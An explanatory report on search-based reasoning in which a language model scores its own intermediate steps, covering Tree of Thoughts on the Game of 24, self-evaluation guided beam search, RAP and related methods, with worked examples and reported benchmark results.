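# Search-based reasoning in which a language model judges its own steps

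## What is step-level feedback, and why let a model supply its own?

In search-based reasoning, a language model solves a problem in stages. At each stage, a program has the model propose several possible next steps, gets a judgement on each, and continues from the ones that look best. Step-level feedback is the judgement on a single step, given before the solution is complete. It used to come from outside the model, for example from a program that checks calculations or a second model trained to grade steps. In self-feedback search, the model that writes the steps also judges them.

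In this report, the generator is the role of proposing steps and the critic is the role of judging them, regardless of what fills each role. The search procedure is a fixed program that uses the critic's judgements to decide which lines of reasoning to extend, drop or return to.

### Chains of steps, and what one bad step does

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a raw score u for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling program draws the next token with probability proportional to exp(u/T), where T is the temperature. When T is near zero, the program almost always picks the highest-scoring token. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so the same question yields different solutions on different runs. Xiao and Zhu (2026) note in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that the average solution may get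 worse as variety increases.

A model that writes out its working before it answers produces a chain of steps. A step here is one unit that the search can accept or reject, such as an equation, a sentence or a short paragraph. The state is the problem together with the steps written so far. Every new token depends on the whole state, including any mistakes. The model can correct an error in a later step, but ordinary sampling never deletes anything, so the error stays in the state.

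Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, assumed that one logical error can derail a much longer solution. Later experiments measured how often this happens, and the rate varies widely. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that the model Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step, cut the chain there and made the model continue. The final answer was wrong in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school word problems, 22.3% on a test of general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The word problems received only numerical corruptions, so the differences could reflect the type of error as well as difficulty. Comparing only numerical corruptions points to difficulty, since they led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on multistep arithmetic from the hard set, compared with 3.9% on the word problems.

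Models trained specifically to reason recover from errors more often in Jia and Mu's tests. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found weaker recovery in one of the same models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They gave it competition mathematics problems with a nearly complete correct solution as its opening step, and it finished correctly 94.8% of the time. When they changed the result in that opening by 1 or 10, accuracy fell to 28.5%. Harder problems probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. The form of the error may also contribute, since a whole worked solution with one wrong number is unusually persuasive.

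### Searching over steps

A wrong step leaves the state before it usable. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examined a small reasoning model on competition problems and found that errors often appear early and spread through steps that each look coherent. Sometimes the model could still reach the right answer from the same intermediate state, so search can help by going back and trying another continuation.

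In a shopping problem that Xiao and Zhu use, Tom buys three pairs of shoes at $40 a pair and two shirts at $20 each, with 10% off the total. Suppose the generator proposes the steps below and a critic gives them these invented scores.

```
Problem
  A   3 pairs are 6 shoes: 6 x 40 = 240         0.6
      A1  Shirts cost 40, so 280 in all         0.3
      A2  Take off 10%: 216                     0.2
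  B   Shoes: 3 x 40 = 120                       0.5
      B1  Shirts cost 40, so 160 in all         0.9
      B2  Shirts cost 20, so 140 in all         0.4
  C   Five items at 60 each: 300                0.2
      C1  Take off 10%: 270                     0.2
      C2  Take off 10 dollars: 290              0.1
```

The right path runs through B and B1 to $144, but the critic slightly prefers A at first.

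*Breadth-first search* extends every state at one depth before going deeper. It looks at A, B and C, then at all six second steps, and so finds B1. With more branches or longer solutions, the number of states soon becomes unmanageable.

*Beam search* limits the number of judgements by keeping only the best few states at each depth. With a beam of two, it drops C, extends A and B, and finds B1 after seven judgements instead of nine. With a beam of one, it extends only A and never reaches B1.

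*Depth-first search* follows one branch down and turns back when the branch looks hopeless. If the program rejects any step that scores under 0.35, it goes to A, rejects A1 and A2, returns to the problem and tries B. Depth-first search needs little memory, but it can spend a long time on a bad branch if the critic overrates it. Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method, used a language model as the judge in both breadth-first and depth-first searches.

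*Monte Carlo tree search* revises its estimate of a step as it learns what lies below. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, trace it to a 2006 paper on computer Go. Each round has four phases:

- Selection walks down the tree, choosing at each fork the step with the highest Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average score found through that step so far, n counts visits to the step, N counts visits to its parent, and the constant c sets how strongly the rule favours neglected steps.
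- Expansion adds new steps from the generator.
- Evaluation scores the new state, either directly or by letting the generator finish the solution and scoring the result.
- Backing up feeds that score into the average of every step on the path.

In the example, suppose the program visits A, B and C once each, then returns to A and finds A1. A's average drops from 0.6 to 0.45. With c at 0.5, the selection rule now gives A 0.87, B 1.09 and C 0.79, so the next visit goes to B. The search has corrected for the critic's initial score of A, but only because the critic's later scores were more accurate than its earlier ones.

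### Rivals that judge no steps

All this machinery has to beat some much simpler methods, which sample complete solutions and leave the steps alone.

*Repeated sampling* means drawing many solutions in the hope that at least one is right. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) defined coverage as the share of problems with at least one correct sample. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with automatic tests to identify correct solutions, a model of that time solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. Without such tests, coverage is only an upper limit on the share of problems solved. On competition mathematics, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised one small model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best improvement in accuracy from voting or trained graders was from 40.50% to 41.41%, because those methods mostly failed to find the correct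 samples.

*Best-of-N* samples N complete solutions, has a critic score each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. The critic only has to judge finished solutions.

*Self-consistency* samples several complete solutions and returns the most common final answer, so it needs no judge. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* that correct solutions reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistakes lead to many different answers. With 40 samples, the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of that period, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The method requires answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers and multiple choice better than essays or proofs.

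Voting fails when a model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote over hundreds of samples is almost never right, so voting does worse than taking a single sample. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports harm of this kind on 56.6% and 65.7% of a set of hard science questions for two families of small models. Stronger models also gain less from voting. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that, on problems modern models mostly solve in one pass, the benefit levels off early and sometimes reverses with many samples. Weighting each vote by the model's confidence doesn't seem to help either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tried seven such schemes across eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably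 beat the plain vote.

So there is room for a better method, but using one carries a risk. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls it a rescue when further checking replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, and a regression when it replaces a right majority answer with a wrong one. Accuracy can improve overall even when there are many regressions.

### Feedback on a step and feedback on an answer

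Answer-level feedback is a judgment of the finished solution, usually of its last line alone. It is easy to produce when the correct answer is known, but it comes too late to steer a search and does not locate the error. Solutions that are right by luck also count as correct. Xiao and Zhu illustrate this with the equation 2x + 4 = 10. A model writes that x must be half of 10, which is 5, then subtracts 2 and gets x = 3. They call the logic completely flawed. That seems a little harsh, because halving both sides gives x + 2 = 5, and subtracting 2 then gives x = 3. The false part is the statement that x is 5, and two careful graders could disagree about how much it matters.

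Step-level feedback is ambiguous because "correct" can mean several things. A step may follow validly from the state even though the state already contains an error. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by discarding everything after the first mistake. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked instead whether all the steps so far were correct. "Correct" can also refer to how likely the state is to lead to the right answer. A search procedure mostly needs this last kind of judgment, though critics often supply one of the others.

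Step-level feedback improved reasoning in one study and final answers in another. Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers on grade-school problems, with error rates of 16.6% for training on answers and 14.8% for training on human-written steps, both with the help of a trained grader. The reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a right answer, 12.4% contained a mistake in the best case of reinforcement learning directly on answers, compared with 3.8% for the best step-based method. Lightman and colleagues used harder mathematics and far more labels, and found that the step-level grader chose better final answers. On fresh exam questions, selecting from 100 solutions per question scored 72.9% with the step-level grader, 63.8% with the answer-level grader and 61.3% with majority voting.

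However, both comparisons involved grading complete solutions, and good step labels do not guarantee that selecting step by step will help. When Uesato and colleagues chose the best candidate after every step, which is much closer to search, final-answer error rose by one to two percentage points.

### What external feedback costs

External feedback is a judgement from anything other than the generating model. The most trustworthy source is a sound verifier, a checker that never accepts a wrong answer. Examples are a program that evaluates an equation and the proof checker of Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics. Running a verifier usually takes little compute, but the generator must first write its reasoning as code or formal statements, and much reasoning can't be written that way. Some automatic checks are also not sound. Xiao and Zhu describe accepting a step if its code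 runs and returns a valid output, but a program can run without errors and still compute the wrong quantity.

A process reward model is a separately trained model that gives each reasoning step a numerical score. It can score steps written in ordinary prose, but its scores are predictions, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that they can be biased, badly calibrated and open to gaming. The main expense is labels, and Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 of them from humans for the steps in 75,000 solutions. A cheaper way to label a step is to have a model finish the solution from that step many times and count how often it reaches the known answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that this removes the need for a human to label each step but still depends on the final answer. The method therefore doesn't help in fields where nobody has an answer key.

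An outcome reward model is trained to score finished solutions. Labeling its training data takes almost no work when there is an answer key, but the labels also reward solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

A stronger language model can also act as a critic without further training, but every call costs money, and there is no stronger critic for the strongest available model.

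Finally, an environment can respond to what the model does, such as when a web page changes, a game ends, or a program crashes. The response is real evidence, but producing it takes time, and some actions are hard to undo. It also may not show whether the task succeeded. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for grading AI agents that operate computers, people spent roughly 800 hours establishing reliable verdicts on recorded runs.

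### Why use the model itself

In *Dancing with Critiques*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue for self-feedback largely because step labels do not exist for many advanced scientific problems and a dedicated verifier takes effort to train and run. A general model can comment on a physics derivation as easily as on algebra, so the same method carries over to fields that have no verifier.

Letting a model supply its own feedback saves more work in preparation than in use. In one such system, the model proposes five candidates for each step, critiques each of them and then chooses one, so it generates eleven pieces of text for every step it accepts. The model will also comment on steps in any field, but its accuracy in each field has to be measured.

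The obvious worry is that the judge may share the author's mistakes.

Measuring a critic requires both its true positive rate, the share of correct steps it accepts, and its false positive rate, the share of wrong steps it accepts. Suppose a critic sees four correct steps and six wrong ones. If it accepts three of the correct steps and two of the wrong ones, its true positive rate is 75% and its false positive rate is 33%. Three of the five accepted steps are correct, so the check raises the share of correct steps from 40% to 60%. A critic that accepts everything has a true positive rate of 100% but is useless, because its false positive rate is also 100%. A sound verifier has a false positive rate of zero, but it can still reject correct steps, for instance because it cannot parse them.

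## What structure do these methods share?

These methods all run the same loop of proposing, judging and selecting steps, whatever serves as the critic. The loop ends when some answers are complete, and the program returns one of them.

### The loop with an outside critic

Let x be the problem and s a state, with x as the initial state. A model's parameters are the numbers learned in training that determine its output. The generator, with parameters θ, produces a step Gθ(s) from s. The critic, with parameters φ, gives s a numerical score Cφ(s).

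```
start     keep = {x}
propose   for each s in keep, draw k steps a1 ... ak from Gθ(s)
extend    write each step onto its state:  s' = s + a
judge     v(s') = Cφ(s')  for every new state
select    keep = SELECT(new states, older states, all scores v)
repeat    from "propose" until the states in keep are complete
answer    return the complete state with the highest v
```

SELECT is the search procedure, and the searches in the shoe-shopping example differ only in SELECT. It receives older states as well as new ones because depth-first search returns to older states and Monte Carlo tree search revises their scores.

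The critic can only choose among the steps the generator proposes. Suppose a problem takes four steps, and one proposal in five is good, independently of the others. A single chain then gets all four steps right 0.16% of the time. With five proposals at each state, at least one is good 67% of the time, so a beam of one with a perfect critic solves 0.67⁴, or 20%, of such problems. Ten proposals raise that to 63%. A wider beam or more proposals can raise these figures, but a better critic can't.

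Designers also have to decide how much of the state to show the critic. A 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues distinguishes three kinds of search, in which the critic judges the whole chain so far, one step in its immediate context, or a complete solution. In the third kind, each move rewrites the entire answer, so there are no separate steps to accept or reject. Smaller units make the feedback more precise but require more branches and judgements.

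### One model in both roles

For self-feedback, the designer uses one prompt to make the model generate a next step and a second prompt to make the same model give a judgement. Mθ(prompt, s) denotes the text that the model produces from a prompt and a state s. The judging line then changes as follows.

```
outside critic    v(s') = Cφ(s')
self-feedback     v(s') = read( Mθ(judging prompt, s') )
```

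Here "read" is a fixed rule that turns the model's text into a number. Some methods take the number from the model's token probabilities instead.

φ occurs in only one line of the loop, so the designer has to rewrite only that line. The proposing line already used θ, and SELECT takes a list of numbers and works the same way whatever produced them. The last line also uses v, so the model now picks the final answer as well as the steps. An engineer who later obtains a trained verifier can swap it in by changing one function call.

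The loop will still run after this change, but it may find fewer right answers because the generator and the critic may now make the same mistakes.

The cost of a judgement changes as well. Wei and colleagues approximate the computation spent on one problem as

cost ≈ 2 · Pg · Tg + 2 · Pc · Tc + V

where Pg and Pc are the parameter counts of generator and critic, Tg and Tc are the tokens that each processes, and V is the cost of any outside checking. In pure self-feedback search Pc equals Pg and V is zero, which leaves 2 · Pg · (Tg + Tc). That can be more expensive than hiring a specialist. Among the methods that Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe is LLaMA-Berry, whose separately trained critic has about 2 billion parameters. If a generator has 70 billion, every token of self-judgement costs roughly 35 times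 as much as a token from a critic of that size. In exchange, nobody has to train a second model or keep it in memory.

### Tree of Thoughts and the Game of 24

Yao and colleagues introduced Tree of Thoughts in 2023, and it is still the usual example of a self-feedback search. One of their test problems was the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once, by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

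Applying the method to a new task requires four choices. *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a programmer's walk-through that reproduces the original prompts, illustrates these choices with the Game of 24 and a creative writing task in which the model must write four paragraphs, each ending with a given sentence.

The first choice is what counts as a step. In the Game of 24, a step is one equation together with the numbers it leaves, such as "13 - 9 = 4 (left: 4 4 10)". Three such steps use up the numbers, and a fourth call to the model combines the three equations into a single expression. The writing task has only one intermediate step, a plan for the passage.

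Next, the designer chooses how to get proposals. The program can call the model several times independently, which suits long and varied steps such as plans. For short steps, independent calls would mostly return the same steps, so the Game of 24 version asks for a list in one call. The list can still contain repeats: in the walk-through, GPT-4 listed seven first steps for 1, 1, 1 and 8, and four of them left 1, 1 and 8.

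The third choice is how the model judges states. It can rate each one separately, or it can compare several and vote for the best. Yao and colleagues used ratings for the Game of 24 and votes for the writing task, reasoning that a passage's coherence is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Votes can be close, as in one run of the walk-through, where the model voted five times on five finished passages and the votes split three to two.

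The last choice is between breadth-first and depth-first search. The breadth-first version keeps only the best b states at each depth, so it is a beam search.

The table below shows how the breadth-first version might begin on 4, 9, 10 and 13. The critic labels each state "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" to judge whether the remaining numbers can make 24. (The released prompt uses "likely" instead of "maybe".) The judgements are invented, but the third column is exact.

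| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes, (10 − 4) × 4 | sure |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, 6 × (13 − 9) | sure |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes, 4 × (9 − 3) | sure |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | Yes, 4 × (19 − 13) | maybe |
| 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 | 2.5, 9, 13 | No | maybe |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No | impossible |

The program asks for each judgement three times, converts the words to numbers and combines them. With the beam width b set to five, it drops 10, 13, 13 and extends the other states. From 4, 4, 10, the generator might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24. The beam still contains 2.5, 9, 13, which cannot reach 24, but keeping it does no harm as long as the beam also keeps a good state.

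In this version, the program extracts the numbers after the word "left" and puts only those in the judging prompt, so the critic estimates whether the state can still succeed but can't check whether the steps were valid. Suppose the generator writes "9 - 4 = 5 (left: 5 9 10)", having crossed out the 13 instead of the 9. Since 5 + 9 + 10 = 24, a faultless critic would answer "sure". The error can be caught only at the end, when a separate prompt has the model judge the finished expression. GPT-4 made this kind of error in the walk-through. When it tried 1, 1, 1 and 8 in a single chain, it used the 8 twice and concluded that ((1 + 1) × 8) + 1 equals 24, when it equals 17.

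### The 2023 results

Yao and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts on 100 games with GPT-4. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes one worked solution from start to finish, GPT-4 solved 4%. Tree of Thoughts solved 45% when it kept one state at each depth and 74% when it kept five.

The comparison between one state and five is cleaner because the prompts, model and critic are the same. It suggests that the critic often ranked a dead end first and a good state slightly lower. The jump from 4% to 45% can't be attributed entirely to the model's judgements, because the step-by-step version also uses different prompts, lists several options before committing to one, and makes many more calls to the model.

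The 74% figure is somewhat uncertain, though not enough to change the overall picture. According to *tree of thought llm*, the paper's code repository, the original experiment ran in a notebook, and a later run scored 69% because of randomness in GPT-4's output. That explanation is plausible, since a score of 74% on 100 games has a standard error of about four percentage points.

The walk-through's run on 1, 1, 1 and 8 gives a rough idea of how many more calls judging takes than proposing. GPT-4 proposed seven options at the first step it was shown, six at the second and four at the third. With lists of that length, a beam of five produces 7 + 30 + 20 = 57 states, and judging each state three times takes 171 calls. Proposing the steps takes only 11. A list of proposals is longer than a judgement, but most of the text the model generates is still judgement. Wei and colleagues (2026) put the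 share of computation that works well for evaluation at roughly 20 to 30%, and they warn that a search that uses most of its computation on judging has little left for exploring. Tree of Thoughts exceeded that share, though it did well on this game.

A short program can solve the Game of 24 without a language model. Four numbers allow at most 36 first steps, then 18, then 6, and the program can try all 3,888 sequences almost instantly. The game is useful for research because a program can establish the true value of every state and so identify exactly when a critic is wrong. Later experiments did this and found that GPT-4 misjudged many proposed solutions. The 2023 success rates show only that the critic's judgements, combined with a beam of five, were good enough for most of these games, not how accurate those judgements were.

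### How the surveys divide the field

The same parts have different names in different methods, and surveys have tried to organize them. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) divides the work into three roles that a language model can play: a policy that proposes actions, an evaluator that judges them, and a transition model that predicts what state an action leads to. It treats the search procedures separately, as programs that call on these roles. Both surveys by Wei and colleagues instead divide the algorithm into a search mechanism, a reward and a transition function.

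| Part of the loop | Li | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Policy | Policy model, outside the three components |
| Critic | Evaluator | Reward |
| Search procedure | Search procedures, built on the roles | Search mechanism |
| Writing a step onto the state | Transition | Transition function |

The transition matters when a step is an action with consequences, but hardly matters for reasoning in text, where the new state is just the old one with another step added. RAP, a 2023 method, uses one model to propose a move, predict the resulting state of the world, and score it. If the prediction is wrong, the score can be misleading even if the critic's judgement of the predicted state is sound.

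Li's scheme has no separate category for self-evaluation. It defines the evaluator as a language model with a judging prompt, whether or not the same model also proposes the steps. Li sorts these evaluators by the kind of question the prompt asks, placing the Game of 24 judgements under classification and Tree of Thoughts' votes under multiple choice. Another group of methods has no judging prompt and takes its scores from the policy, using token probabilities or how often the policy repeats an action. Even this group is not limited to self-evaluation, because Li includes Q*, which can use a stronger model's policy to estimate how good a step is.

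Wei and colleagues come closer in their 2026 survey. Within Monte Carlo tree search, they separate methods that train a dedicated evaluator, such as ReST-MCTS*, from methods that reuse the generating model, such as RAP. ReST-MCTS* trains its value model on labelled chains of reasoning. But they discuss Tree of Thoughts separately, under searches guided by heuristics, and call its approach direct state evaluation. So RAP and Tree of Thoughts are classified separately because only RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search, even though in both a model judges its own proposals. This division is awkward for questions about self-judgement, since a critic's mistakes about a state are the same whichever search procedure uses its judgements.

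The word "external" is another source of confusion. In their 2025 survey, Wei and colleagues describe the reward in any test-time search as external, including rewards that the generating model writes itself. They are contrasting search with training: a search uses the reward to solve one problem and then discards it, whereas training builds it into the parameters. Whether the feedback comes from outside the model is a separate matter. Their formula for a search does keep the two apart. It looks for the plan p that maximises

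Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ) + Hθ(s_T, p)

where R is a task-specific reward from outside, γ is a factor that gives later rewards less weight, and Hθ is the frozen model's own estimate of the plan and the state s_T in which it ends. Self-feedback search is the special case in which R is zero everywhere and only Hθ guides the search.

In practice R is often not quite zero, even in methods with a reputation for self-evaluation.

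### Testing whether feedback is wholly self-generated

Feedback is wholly self-generated if the model that generates the steps also makes every judgement the search uses, based only on the problem, the state and its own parameters. A reader can check whether a real system meets this definition by listing everything that affects which states survive, when the search stops and which answer it returns, then identifying who or what produced each item.

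A thought experiment can identify many of the cases that such a list might miss. If someone replaced the answer key with a wrong one but kept the problem, the model and the random draws the same, a wholly self-generated search would take the same path and return the same answer, and only its score would change. If the search would go differently, the key was influencing it.

Outside information most often enters at the end, as a check on the final answer. PG-TD, a method for writing programs, scores a finished program by the share of public test cases it passes, which is clearly not self-judgement. Milder forms of outside feedback are easier to overlook. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, RAP combines the model's own scores with a check on whether the blocks have reached the goal arrangement. This check doesn't use an answer key, because the goal is part of the problem,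 but it is still done by a program rather than the model. The program examines an arrangement that the model has predicted, so if the prediction is wrong, the check can approve a plan that fails.

How a method selects its final answer also matters. rStar scores its paths by how well the model's own samples agree, but before choosing an answer it has a second small model try to reproduce part of each path. Researchers can also bring in the correct answer when they score results. If a search returns five answers and they count the problem as solved when any of them is right, they are using the answer key to make the final selection. *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* avoids this by cutting the beam to one state at the last step, so that the critic has to select a single answer.

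Environments supply outside information throughout the search. LATS, a 2023 method for agents that browse websites or use tools, carries out each action and reads the response before it scores the new state. Li points out that this only works where actions are reversible, because the search has to go back and try others. The model may write the score, but it uses evidence it couldn't have produced alone. This is an advantage for someone who wants a working agent, and a problem only if the result is cited as evidence that models can judge their own steps.

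LATS also ends its search as soon as it completes the task successfully, and stopping on a result known to be correct can raise the success rate substantially. Suppose a model solves 4% of problems at the first attempt and gets up to ten attempts at each, stopping when it is right. If every attempt at every problem has the same independent chance of success, the success rate is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. The rate is lower when some problems are much harder than others, but any increase over 4% comes entirely from knowing when to stop, since no step has been judged and the model has not improved.

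Tree of Thoughts does not use ground-truth feedback, but one of the baselines it was compared with did. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 revise its Game of 24 answers repeatedly, and they used the ground truth to tell it whether an equation was correct. Tree of Thoughts did better without this information, which makes its result more impressive. The baseline's score also doesn't measure how well GPT-4 could have revised its answers unaided.

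Worked examples in the critic's prompt are the hardest to classify. The prompt for the Game of 24 contains eight sets of numbers, each with a short attempt and a verdict that a person chose. Swapping the answer key doesn't affect these examples, because they are fixed before the search begins. But they still give the critic outside information about how to judge, and they differ mainly in quantity from the 800,000 human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected to train a critic.

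The examples encourage the critic to keep a state when a quick look doesn't settle whether it can make 24. Two of the eight are labeled "likely", with the explanation "I cannot obtain 24 now, but numbers are within a reasonable range". One of these is 5, 7, 8, which cannot make 24, and the other is 5, 6, 6, which can, since 5 × 6 − 6 = 24. Someone checking the prompt for accuracy would want to correct both labels, but they make some sense as instructions for a search, because with a beam of five, keeping a bad state usually does less harm than losing a good one.

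Examples can also contain the answer to a specific problem. A third set in the prompt is 4, 4, 10, with the calculation (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 and the verdict "sure". These numbers remain when the generator starts on 4, 9, 10, 13 with 13 − 9 = 4. The prompt that produces the final expression also includes 4, 9, 10, 13, with a full solution. The model could therefore judge this puzzle correctly by copying. Most puzzles don't overlap with the prompts this closely, but it would be useful to count how many of the 100 test games can reach one of the eight examples.

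Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24 narrowly fails to meet the strict definition of wholly self-generated feedback. The model makes every judgement, including the one on the finished expression, but its prompts contain eight human verdicts as examples. A version with only a plain instruction would meet the definition, and its success rate would better indicate what the model can do in a field where nobody has written example verdicts.

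These distinctions affect how to interpret reported gains from search. Wei and colleagues report that in mathematics and programming, where numerical checkers or unit tests can confirm an answer, Monte Carlo tree search commonly brings gains of 10 to 40% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. For open-ended writing, where there is nothing to check against, they find that search usually does only slightly better than a strong method without search.

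## How does a model turn its judgement of a step into a score?

A search procedure needs numbers to compare, but a language model produces text. Tree of Thoughts gets its numbers by giving words such as "sure" fixed values or by counting votes. This allows only a few different scores, so two states rated "likely" can tie even if the model was much more confident about one of them. The model's token probabilities give a finer scale, and most of the methods below use them.

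### The probability of a verdict

Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, ask the model a multiple-choice question after every step. They give it the problem and the steps so far, and ask whether the latest step is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The step's score, C, is the probability the model assigns to the token "A". The program reads this probability without having the model write out any reasoning first.

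The method combines C with P, the probability that the generator gave to the text of the step. The score of a state is a product over all the steps in it:

E = ∏ P^λ · C^(1−λ)

The weight λ sets how much the generator's probability counts. Xie and colleagues used 0.5 throughout, which makes each step's score the geometric mean of P and C.

In the shoe-shopping problem, suppose the generator writes the mistaken step about six shoes with probability 0.30 and the correct step about three pairs with probability 0.20. The critic scores the steps 0.40 and 0.90, respectively.

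```
6 shoes:  6 x 40 = 240     √(0.30 x 0.40) = 0.35
3 pairs:  3 x 40 = 120     √(0.20 x 0.90) = 0.42
```

The generator rates the wrong step higher, but the critic's rating outweighs this. If the next correct step has a P of 0.50 and a C of 0.80, it scores 0.63, and the state with both steps scores 0.42 × 0.63, or about 0.27. Scores shrink as the chain grows, but this isn't a problem in a beam search, which only compares states with the same number of steps.

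In the main experiments, the beam held five states and the generator proposed sixteen steps for each, giving 80 candidates at every depth. To find a single solution, the program keeps the five with the highest E. To collect varied solutions for a vote, it draws five at random, with probability proportional to exp(E/τ). With τ at 0.5, a value used in the experiments, a draw between the two steps above would give them chances of 46% and 54%. The program halves τ after each step so that later choices depend more on the scores.

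Xie and colleagues tested the method with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, each step was a line of Python, and an interpreter ran the finished program to get the answer. Codex solved 72.0% of the problems with one program and no search, and 80.2% with one search. Voting over the results of several searches raised this to 85.5%, compared with 80.4% for self-consistency.

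To gain the extra five points, the searches used about 550,000 tokens per problem, compared with 7,400 for self-consistency. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the search figure includes text that the critic only reads, while the self-consistency figure covers only text that the model writes. Reading a token takes less compute than writing one, so the true compute ratio is probably lower than 74 to 1. Still, even one search used 27,700 tokens and scored 80.2%, no better than self-consistency with about a quarter as many tokens.

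Much of the improvement from a single search also had little to do with self-judgement. Searching with only the generator's probabilities solved 77.1% of the problems, which accounts for 5.1 of the 8.2 points gained. Searching with only the critic's scores solved fewer, 74.5%, even though those scores separated right from wrong finished solutions better than the generator's probabilities did. Perhaps most individual lines in a solution to a school problem look correct, so the critic would give many of them nearly equal scores.

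A comparison at similar token counts gives better evidence for the method. Using Llama-2 13B, an open model from Meta, Xie and colleagues reduced the search to two proposals per state. The search solved 46.1% of GSM8K with 12,600 tokens per problem, while self-consistency solved 41.8% with 13,900. The search also scored higher on four other sets of arithmetic problems, by 0.8 to 5.9 points.

On commonsense questions it fell slightly behind, with 70.6% against 71.0% on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, and 74.0% against 74.4% on CommonsenseQA. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the shorter chains, which give errors less room to build up. Their results with Codex fit this explanation. The gain on GSM8K was 5.5 points for solutions of fewer than seven steps and 9.8 points for those of nine or more, and on StrategyQA it rose from 0.3 points for the shortest chains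 to 3.4 for the longest. But the critic was also less informative on commonsense questions, where its scores for right and wrong solutions had nearly the same distribution, so longer chains would not necessarily have helped.

Things other than correctness also affected the scores. In one example, a program with the right answer got low scores, apparently because of its variable names. Steps that hedged with phrases such as "it seems" tended to score lower too.

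The method needs token probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-4 at the time. When Xie and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a critic, they asked for a yes-or-no verdict three times and averaged the results, so the score could take only four values.

### Predicting what a step leads to

Judging the latest step reveals little about where it leads. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) also had the model predict the next state. In their method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), a step in a word problem is a smaller question, such as "How much do the shoes cost?" The same model answers it, and the answer becomes part of the new state.

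RAP can score a step with any mixture of four rewards:

- Likelihood is the log probability that the generator gave to the step.
- Confidence comes from sampling several predictions of the next state and taking the share that agree with the most common one.
- Self-evaluation is the probability of "Yes" when a prompt asks the model whether the step is correct.
- A task-specific rule is a score computed by a program, such as the number of goal conditions that a predicted arrangement of blocks meets.

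For word problems, Hao and colleagues changed the self-evaluation question to ask whether the smaller question was helpful. They combined the resulting helpfulness score, h, with the confidence, c, as h^α · c^(1−α). Suppose the model gives the question about the shoes a helpfulness of 0.80, and three of its four sampled answers are $120, so the confidence is 0.75. With α at 0.5, the reward is √(0.80 × 0.75), or about 0.77.

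RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search. On word problems, the Q in its selection rule is the best average reward along any path found through the step so far. One path might follow the shoe question with two steps that scored 0.90 and 0.60, for an average of 0.76 including the shoe question's own score. Another might follow it with one step that scored 0.50, for an average of 0.64. The shoe question's Q would then be 0.76. Averaging prevents a solution from losing just because it has more steps, which could happen if the search compared paths of different lengths by a product such as E.

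The rewards also guide the search before it has any finished paths. An unvisited step gets a provisional Q from the rewards that take little computation. To complete a path, the program repeatedly proposes several steps and follows the one that scores highest on these rewards. It leaves out confidence at this stage because measuring it takes several samples per step. When the search ends, the program returns the path from the round with the highest reward or combines the answers from all the rounds.

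With LLaMA-33B, an earlier Meta model, a single chain of thought solved 29.4% of GSM8K and self-consistency with ten samples solved 46.8%. Ten rounds of RAP solved 48.6% when the program returned one path, and 51.6% when it combined the answers. Comparing ten rounds with ten samples favours RAP, because a round proposes and scores several options at every depth, while a sample is one pass through the problem.

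Hao and colleagues also varied the rewards on the first 300 problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Rewards | One round | Ten rounds | Ten rounds, answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 35.0 | 44.7 | 49.0 |
| Confidence and likelihood | 37.3 | 42.3 | 44.3 |
| Confidence and self-evaluation | 41.0 | 45.0 | 50.3 |

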